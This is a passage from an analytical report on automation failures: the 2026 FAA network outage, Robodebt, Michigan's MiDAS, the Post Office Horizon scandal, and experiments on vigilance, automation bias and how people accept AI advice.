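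If the technician's decision was the main cause, the FAA might need only better procedures. But if the two types of router are incompatible, the danger exists wherever they are connected, and the FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers. Officials have pointed out that L3Harris had put the same device into service at least 68 times without trouble. By the statistical rule used earlier for automated plants, 68 successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 4.4%. At that rate, 3,600 conversions would produce nearly 160 failures. The rule also assumes that the sites are alike, but the earlier ones may not have had a faulty line.

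Officials have said almost unanimously that AI was not involved. The day after the outage, Bedford said he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons,'*. Two days later, the Homeland Security Secretary suggested superintelligence as a cause, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*. Bedford's first statement came before the FAA had an explanation, so it was weak evidence at the time. The later accounts are better evidence because the FAA, its contractor and the router's manufacturer disagree about almost everything else, yet none of them says AI contributed to the failure.

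### The same network in 2009

One router had nearly taken down this network before, in an outage on 19 November 2009 that the DOT Office of Inspector General (2010) investigated. Harris Corporation, since merged into L3Harris, was moving services to new fibre-optic equipment at the time. Robert Mann, an airline analyst quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues*, found the official explanation for the later outage implausible and doubted that one router could take down a national network.

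On 21 October 2009, a Harris engineer misconfigured a temporary router in Los Angeles. When the link to Salt Lake City came back after that day's work, traffic returned to its proper routes, which hid the mistake. Four weeks later, an engineer replacing a router in Los Angeles copied the faulty configuration into the new one. Once the link went live, the network began sending traffic from across the country through Los Angeles to Salt Lake City, over a connection too small to carry it. The failure blocked about three-quarters of the network's fibre routes. It affected 129 facilities instead of the 21 that the work should have affected, and delayed 820 flights.

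Harris took five hours to find the problem. It had a tool that was supposed to raise an alarm when any router's processor ran above 60% of capacity for ten minutes. But a filter meant to silence repeated alarms from one router at a test center had a configuration error, and it silenced the alarms from every router on the network. Without those alarms, the engineers pursued the wrong problem. They first considered reversing recent changes to routers at the Los Angeles center and the command center in Virginia, then sent a technician to reset another router serving Los Angeles, which was not the cause.

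Harris repaired the alarm tool and the FAA removed the temporary routers, but the inspector general warned that critical outages were still possible as more services moved to the new equipment. Bedford told the House subcommittee that the 2009 outage had led to procedures for introducing design changes safely. "I don't think those have been effective," he said, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

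L3Harris's record between the two outages looked excellent, and its sales material gave the network's reliability as 99.99971% (L3Harris, 2025). If that is a share of time, it allows about a minute and a half of failure a year, so four hours of instability would equal more than 150 years of allowed failure. The figure may still be accurate as an average over the network's 29,000 services, but an average doesn't show whether services fail one at a time, which controllers can usually work around, or all together.

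### Complexity, coupling and the decision to stop

In Perrow's terms, Bedford's testimony suggests that the ground stop was more a system accident than a component failure. A faulty line, a new router and an old network combined in a way that surprised Bedford, the head of the FAA, who described it as "a dormant vulnerability" in the design. The flood also spread from a backup line, which fits Perrow's argument that safeguards create new paths for failure.

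There is also a good case that the disruption was avoidable. The first installation had already failed, and somebody could have tested the line before the second attempt. The work took place on one of the busiest afternoons of the week. In NPR's *Why the U.S. air traffic control system still relies on an 'antique' network* (2026), William Voss, a former FAA executive, says he can't imagine scheduling it then without great time pressure, and the head of the technicians' union would have chosen a midnight shift. The exact sequence may have been unforeseeable, but the 2009 outage had already shown that a mistake with one router could spread nationally. Perrow's theory explains why a small job in Arkansas disrupted 17 centers better than it explains why anyone was doing the job that way at that hour.

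The network was tightly coupled, since the disturbance spread before technicians could isolate it. Air traffic has more slack, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and aircraft carry reserve fuel and can divert. Stopping departures added more slack by keeping out new traffic while controllers dealt with the aircraft already flying. Business Standard reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time and that all landed safely.

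The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights and 1.5 million disrupted passengers. But the FAA made the decision within about 24 minutes, without knowing the cause or needing to know it. FirstEnergy could have cut off some of its customers and Texaco's staff could have shut down their unit, and both companies would have lost far less.

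It helped the FAA that its controllers could not miss the failure. In AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*, a Chicago controller reports losing all radio frequencies as well as the automation for handing over flights. The ground stop was also safe partly because some radio and radar stayed in service, according to the FAA. If everything had failed, stopping departures would have done much less for the aircraft already in the air.

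### Silence as evidence of health

At Three Mile Island, the operators took an unlit lamp to mean that a valve was closed. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean their lines were in service, and Harris's engineers lost hours in 2009 because a filter had removed the signals that would have led them to Salt Lake City. In each case, the failing system produced a reading that would have been normal in a healthy one, and nothing on the display distinguished the two.

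The 2026 outage only partly fits this pattern. The technician did not know about the faulty line, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether his equipment wrongly showed it as sound or nobody had checked it. The controllers had plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

An AI system added to a control room would rely on the same instruments as the operators. A model that received the signal from the Three Mile Island lamp could conclude that the valve had closed, as the operators there did. A program that compared the lamp with the falling pressure and the hot pipe might have done better, because it could have flagged the contradiction within minutes, without being slowed by fatigue or 100 alarms. That advantage depends on having independent measurements to compare, and on training or rules that make the system treat an instrument as possibly faulty rather than dismiss the reading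 that contradicts it.

Missing data is a harder problem because the last value from a frozen source may still look plausible, like the out-of-date repair list in the earlier grid example. SMART's users could hardly check every data stream themselves, so the tool would need to show how old its data is and withhold a recommendation when an important source has stopped. A tool that depends on the network it helps to supervise could also stop working when people most need it.

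Sorting alarms is one of the more attractive uses of AI in a control room. Reducing Milford Haven's 275 alarms to five would have given the operators more than two minutes for each. But the software would have selected which 270 to hide, as the filter did on a larger scale in 2009. Harris could correct that filter by changing its configuration. If a learned filter treated a rare warning as noise, engineers would first have to notice that an alarm was missing, and then they might find no single setting to correct.

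## What inquiries into automated decisions by institutions found

During the ground stop of November 2026, controllers knew at once that something had failed because they lost their radios. A mistake by software in a benefits office is harder to recognize, because it reaches a household as a letter that looks like any other official letter. The household can't tell whether thousands of others have received the same one. The harm can build up for years before anyone with the power to stop it accepts that there is a fault.

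Public inquiries, court judgments and agencies' own reviews provide most of the evidence on failures in institutions' automated decisions. Inquiries can demand internal documents and question officials, so they can often establish who knew what and when. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But inquiries usually start after a scandal, so they can't show how many automated schemes work well.

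### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Software compared the income people had declared to the department with the income their employers had declared to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software divided that total by the number of fortnights.

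For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim a benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

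Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning less than in the rest of the year, so averaging moves income into the fortnights when they were on a benefit. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission wrote on Austaxpolicy that the method worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

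Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches between the two sets of records and could ask employers for payroll details. The scheme removed this check and left recipients to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. If they did not respond or could not find the payslips, the software used the average. Staff had sometimes used this faulty method before the scheme began in 2015, but automation allowed the department to apply it to far more people, without anyone who might notice that a result made no sense. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found that the software had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

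The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government kept it for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight bodies held inquiries and that the first tier of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each ruling settled only one person's debt and set no precedent. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", which the Australian government quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

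### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. According to Government Technology, the state's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some dating back to 2007. MiDAS automated all four stages of the task: gathering wage and benefit records, comparing them, determining whether a claimant had committed fraud, and imposing a penalty.

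Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud findings in this period. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state initially reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. The 93% figure is the best known about MiDAS, but it describes only the cases in that first review.

The state's final review covered about 62,800 cases in which the person had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, the computer started 22,589 of the cases and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of these. These figures imply that the agency reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,200 cases that the computer decided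 alone.

Cases with human involvement therefore had about half the error rate of those without it, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. But an error rate of 44% is very poor for a safeguard. One reason is wage averaging. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim review of the investigators' cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals up to that point. Robodebt made the same mistake, but averaged over a year instead of 13 weeks. An investigator who starts from a case the computer flagged and uses the same averaged wages is not an independent check.

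The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. If so, the software was better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud, because fraud requires intent, which wage records can't show. The agency had an interest in this explanation because it makes the mistakes look smaller. Even if the agency was right, people who had only been overpaid did not deserve a fraud penalty.

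*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that a state audit found the unemployment agency had failed to give adequate notice in 2014, so many of the accused could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld.

The governor's office then said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Congressman Sander Levin replied that the US Department of Labor had told his side otherwise, according to Michigan Public (2016). The state also said that a person had reviewed every automatic fraud flag since August 2015, which a lawyer for claimants disputed. The 44% figure suggests that this dispute matters less than both sides assumed, because a person can review every flag and still approve many wrong ones.

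### Horizon and the burden of proof

Subpostmasters run branches of the UK Post Office. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, has so far published one volume of its final report, in July 2025, on the human impact and compensation. It is now giving people it intends to criticise a chance to respond, and will publish the remaining volumes together. The first volume's *Introduction* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) finds that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry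 concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's estimate that UK courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people. The inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how a software fault could end in a conviction. Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure within the Horizon accounting system, and could not open a new accounting period until they had submitted a statement for the old one. They could call a helpline, but the Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even after they had challenged it. Some paid with their own or borrowed money. Others who could not pay committed an offence by entering false figures to hide a loss that did not exist.

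A change in the law had made it easier to use Horizon's figures in court. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

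Subpostmasters could rarely show that the Horizon accounting system was at fault, because Fujitsu held the evidence. Fujitsu kept logs of known faults and a complete record of the keystrokes in each branch. It could also alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had a contractual right to this information, but the judges knew of no case among the 42 before them in which it had disclosed the fault logs. In its summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the court concluded that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It quashed 39 of the convictions and upheld the other three, because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data.

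Lawyers can disagree about how much harm the presumption itself did. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* calls the change in the law fatal for the subpostmasters and notes that the Post Office had argued for it. It traces the change to a mistaken belief that operators can usually see computer errors. But the old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters, since the Post Office could have called a witness to say that Horizon was working, as the Post Office insisted for years. The appeal judges based their decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made that failure easier, because the Post Office could rely on Horizon without examining it first.

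Abolishing the presumption would also slow the courts, because computer records appear in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences, and each system would have to be proved reliable. The government therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

Complaints about Horizon began almost as soon as it came into use, and an internal Post Office document linked it to unexplained losses as early as November 2000. *Computer Weekly* published subpostmasters' accounts in 2009. The following year a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a report defending the system, citing past prosecutions as support. But those prosecutions had relied on Horizon, so they were not independent evidence that it worked. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose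 any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office therefore had a strong reason not to investigate the complaints, although it was best placed to do so. A High Court judge did not rule on Horizon's reliability until the end of 2019, in a case brought by about 550 claimants.

### Appeals as an alarm system

Institutions often treat the right to appeal as a safeguard against errors in automated decisions. In all three cases the person appealing needed evidence that was hard to get.

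| System | What the person had to show | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight, up to several years earlier | Old payslips, which people had lost or never kept |
| MiDAS | That there had been no fraud | Inadequate notice, so the deadline could pass |
| Horizon | That the software had caused the shortfall | Fault logs held by Fujitsu |

An institution may learn little even from successful appeals, depending on how it counts them. An agency might send out 1,000 fraud notices, of which 850 are wrong. If 50 people appeal and 46 win, the agency can truthfully report that more than 95% of its notices stand, because it overturned only 46 of the 1,000. It could also report that 92% of appeals succeed. The second figure is a much better warning that the notices are unreliable, but managers can dismiss it by arguing that only people with strong cases appeal.

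Checking a random sample of all the decisions, including those that nobody challenged, avoids this argument. If staff examine 100 of the notices and find 85 wrong, the true error rate is very probably between 78% and 92%. A few people could do this in the first month. Michigan's first review covered over 22,000 cases, and the state published the results more than a year after it had stopped its automatic findings. A sample of 100 would have been enough to show that the findings were unsafe.

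The sample has to test the decision against independent evidence. Reviewers of Robodebt would have found the problem quickly by telephoning a hundred employers, but would have found no errors if they had only repeated the system's division. For Horizon, reviewers would have needed to compare a disputed shortfall with Fujitsu's fault logs and keystroke records.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when automation fails, the operator closest to the system can take the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

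The subpostmasters fit this idea well. They worked with Horizon every day and had to answer for its figures, but they could neither inspect the software nor correct it. The Court of Appeal noted that each conviction appeared to confirm that the system was reliable, so the convictions also protected Horizon's reputation. Unlike the operators in the two accidents Elish describes, whose actions had made things worse, many subpostmasters had done nothing wrong, and in many branches no money was missing.

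Robodebt and MiDAS fit this idea less well. The people who suffered most were members of the public, who did not operate the software. They bore the burden of its errors because they had to disprove its conclusions, but counting them as operators would make the idea so broad that it applied to anyone a machine harmed. The staff who had once checked the cases could not absorb much blame, because the agencies had taken them out of the process.

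Blame also moved toward senior officials over time. After the first review in Michigan, the state reassigned the director of its unemployment agency, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined the conduct of six people referred by the Royal Commission, including senior officials and a former minister. Elish's idea therefore describes the years before an official inquiry better than the years after it. It also doesn't explain the concealment in the Horizon case. The Post Office knew of serious problems and withheld information about them, which is a more direct explanation than a general tendency to blame the nearest person.

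### Human error and learned systems

None of the three systems used modern AI. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and Horizon was an accounting program with bugs.

Returning decisions to people doesn't guarantee accuracy, as defenders of automation can point out. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had ended its automatic fraud findings, judges reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard. That figure covers only people who appealed, some of whom may have been contesting older decisions, and the agency says hearings often brought out new facts.

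In October 2025, Canada's auditor general published an audit that tested both the staff and the chatbot, Charlie, at the country's tax agency. When auditors telephoned with general questions about personal income tax, staff answered only 17% correctly. Charlie answered two of six test questions correctly, but six questions are too few to compare it with staff, because a chatbot with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78% could plausibly get that score. The audit does show that an agency can't assume its staff are a reliable standard for judging a machine. It covered advice rather than decisions, but a taxpayer who follows wrong advice may still have to pay the tax and interest.

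Automation also makes errors easier to correct once an agency decides to do so. A wrong rule in software affects every similar case, so the agency can search its records for the people affected and correct the rule once. Michigan could identify tens of thousands of cases to review. If a hundred clerks had each misunderstood the law in a different way, the state would have had to read the files one at a time to find their mistakes.

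Learned systems may lose part of that advantage. A Robodebt recipient with payslips and a calculator could show exactly where the software went wrong, and a lawyer could then look for the same error in other cases. PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), written by academics who study algorithms in criminal justice, argues that even a software expert may struggle to explain how a learned algorithm works. They want the party relying on the evidence to be required to prove it is sound. The Royal Commission's proposal that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine would have exposed income averaging immediately, but publishing a model's millions of numerical settings would reveal much less.

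A generative model may also produce different answers to the same question, and a supplier may replace the model between a decision and the appeal. A tribunal that ran the case again might get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the applicant had received it too. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep the input, the output and the exact version of the model for every decision, and give them to the person who appeals.

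## Experiments on monitoring machines and accepting their advice

Michigan's investigators approved many wrong fraud findings in cases that software had referred to them, but the state's records can't show whether they would have made the same mistakes without the software. Experiments can answer that kind of question by giving some participants a machine and others none. Researchers also decide when the machine will be wrong, so they know which errors participants should have caught.

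### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a hand that moved one step every second. Occasionally the hand jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. He reported in 1948 that servicemen on a two-hour watch missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

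Psychologists call this sustained alertness for rare signals vigilance. Bainbridge relied on such studies when she argued that nobody can keep watching a quiet display for more than half an hour. Mackworth's participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of the watch, which supports a milder claim. Missing more than a quarter of the signals would be tolerable only if the display had a backup.

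Unlike most operators, Mackworth's participants had only one task and no machine to rely on. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, that share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

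After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Tiredness from staring at a display therefore can't explain the result. When two manual tasks competed for their attention, participants looked less often at the job the machine seemed to be doing. The changing routine may have reminded them to look.

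The paper's title puts "complacency" in quotation marks, and the word calls for caution because it implies that people checked less than they should have. A participant who neglected the gauges to keep the aircraft on course may have divided limited attention sensibly. The experiment shows that people miss more of a machine's failures when its performance is steady and they are busy with other tasks, which matters to a designer whether or not those people deserve criticism.

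Studies of partly automated cars, in which the driver has to watch the road while the car steers, have given less consistent results. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some earlier studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

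### Following advice that the instruments contradict

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on machine advice. They wanted to separate omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where people act on wrong advice from the machine.

In the experiment, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

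The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong and that the instruments were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka gives the totals and most of the figures that make them up, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
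|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students who had never had an aid. Aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed them all. The unaided students' perfect score in that row means little, because they received no wrong instructions.

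Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the gap between the groups a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, because the aid was right most of the time. They gained about 11 correct responses from it and lost about six. The aid would still have done more harm than good if each mistake made when it failed did more than 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary missed event.

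The aid gave correct notice of 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated the figure at about 81%. Overestimating its accuracy therefore doesn't explain why they followed it. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and the link was stronger for commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). They answered those questions afterwards, though, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their own behaviour.

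Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a fault of attitude, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, when several different mechanisms can make a person miss a problem that an alerting system failed to flag. A student who has stopped scanning the gauges needs different help from one who sees the gauge and doubts it. The 1999 experiment could not distinguish the two cases, because it recorded button presses but not where people looked.

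A colleague may not help much either. In a later experiment that Skitka reports, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. The second student had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch for events, so the role was fairly similar to that of a busy co-pilot.

### The dispute over degree of automation

The aid in these experiments gave advice and left the student to act. An experiment can also vary how much of the task the machine does. Endsley describes a "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Both effects should grow as the machine does more.

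Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation on the same task. Each experiment measured routine performance, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or the operator's awareness of the situation beforehand. As the degree of automation rose, operators performed better in routine conditions and reported less workload, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the earlier grid example, that is the step from forecasting an overload to recommending a switching plan.

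Few of these experiments had tested real operators in complex workplaces. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three levels of automation. A valve failed to close during the exercise.

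The crews dealt with the stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation. Their workload did not change as the model predicted, and their measured awareness rose with more automation instead of falling. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. Their doubts had built up over a longer period, and their 2018 conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list simulator studies going back to 1997, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

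Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the model. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis. Their main objection was that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation fails, but in the simulator the automation kept working and the plant failed. An assistant that works properly could easily help a crew manage a stuck valve. A test of the model would have required the procedure system to recommend a wrong step, overlook a critical fault or stop working.

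Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had assessed whether operators knew which plant readings were important in a given situation. Wickens and colleagues answered that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant, and that an operator can know a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island were in roughly that position when they trusted the relief valve's lamp.

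The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have found the routine half of the trade-off. It had only eight crews in each condition. A comparison of eight crews that each work under both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' changes. That is a very large effect for psychology, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. The small sample does not explain the rise in awareness, which the study did detect, so the objection to that result has to concern how awareness was measured.

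The reply is less convincing about the operators' own opinions. When Jamieson and Skraaning asked the crews about out-of-the-loop problems, the ratings followed the pattern the model predicts, and Wickens and colleagues thought those ratings deserved more weight. But a review of 37 studies, cited by Endsley, found that people are poor judges of their own awareness. The ratings justify further study but can't outweigh measured performance.

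The simulator study covered only faults in the plant, and it found no sign that automation dulls a trained crew's response to them. The pooled experiments covered breakdowns of the automation itself, but mostly with people who did not do the job for a living. An operator needs to know about both cases, since the plant failed at Three Mile Island and the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy. The missing experiment would put licensed crews in a realistic simulator with a procedure system that gives bad advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces and asked other researchers to continue the work.

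### Experiments with AI

In the experiments described so far, the machine was a program whose mistakes the researchers had scripted. More recent studies use AI, and some test professionals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people, drawn from a general sample and not from one profession, checked an AI's suggestions while annotating data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also let more errors through. The researchers assigned the extra effort at random, so it probably caused the drop in corrections. They could not assign attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways. The finding about effort applies directly to software that lets staff accept a recommendation with one click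 but makes them fill in a form to reject it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

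The AI helped on average. Participants' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some laboratory tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants moved their estimates across that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a wrong answer in 29 of the 560 judgements, but turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, or about 7%.

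Both results can come from a habit of compromising with the AI. On average, participants' final estimates were about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. If two estimates have separate errors, their average is usually more accurate than either. But suppose a sample contains 18% tumour cells, the pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%. The halfway point is 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. A doctor who always compromises this way will be closer to the truth in most cases but will sometimes turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

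The denominator of the 7% figure includes cases in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the share of correct judgements that bad advice overturned must be higher. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who are typically off by 13 points will sometimes cross a threshold just by estimating twice, so the advice may not have caused every reversal. Some of the average improvement could also have come from practice, because the round with the AI always came second.

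Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in those cases were larger under pressure, at 28 points instead of 19, but 38 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Across all judgements, participants moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. That difference was statistically significant, so it is better evidence of an effect. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate.

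Several randomised trials have tested whether doctors diagnose better with a language model. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise three of them in *AI Consilium*. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial by the same group in 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer.

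The third trial, by Everett and colleagues (2026), is the most favourable to AI. It compared clinicians using conventional resources with clinicians who received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both ways of using the AI improved diagnosis, even though Endsley had worried that someone who reads the AI's answer first can no longer review it independently.

However, the clinicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process to catch the AI's mistakes would hope that the two together do better than either alone. An average score can't show whether the doctor catches those mistakes, because a doctor might correct a few dangerous errors while also changing some correct answers to wrong ones. Researchers would need to report separately how clinicians did on the cases the AI got wrong, as the pathology study did.

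Doctors make worse decisions when researchers deliberately give them wrong advice. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites another in which doctors reading chest X-rays did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or from a human colleague made no difference. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, which they can detect only if their experiments include advice from a person.

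Shin's own experiments tested AI models rather than people, but they are relevant to omission errors. He wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans that showed both a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four models to list every significant finding, their answers included the urgent problem almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, only 8% to 53% of answers mentioned the urgent problem, depending on the model. Some of these models are much less capable than current ones.

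People have the same weakness. In a study that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. A radiologist and an AI that are both looking for nodules are poor independent checks on each other, because the narrow task can make both miss other things in the scan.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Participants in most of these experiments erred by following the machine. Operators also err by ignoring it, and often for a good reason.

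Suppose a grid company uses software to screen 100,000 decisions, of which one in 1,000 contains a fault. The software catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All decisions | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

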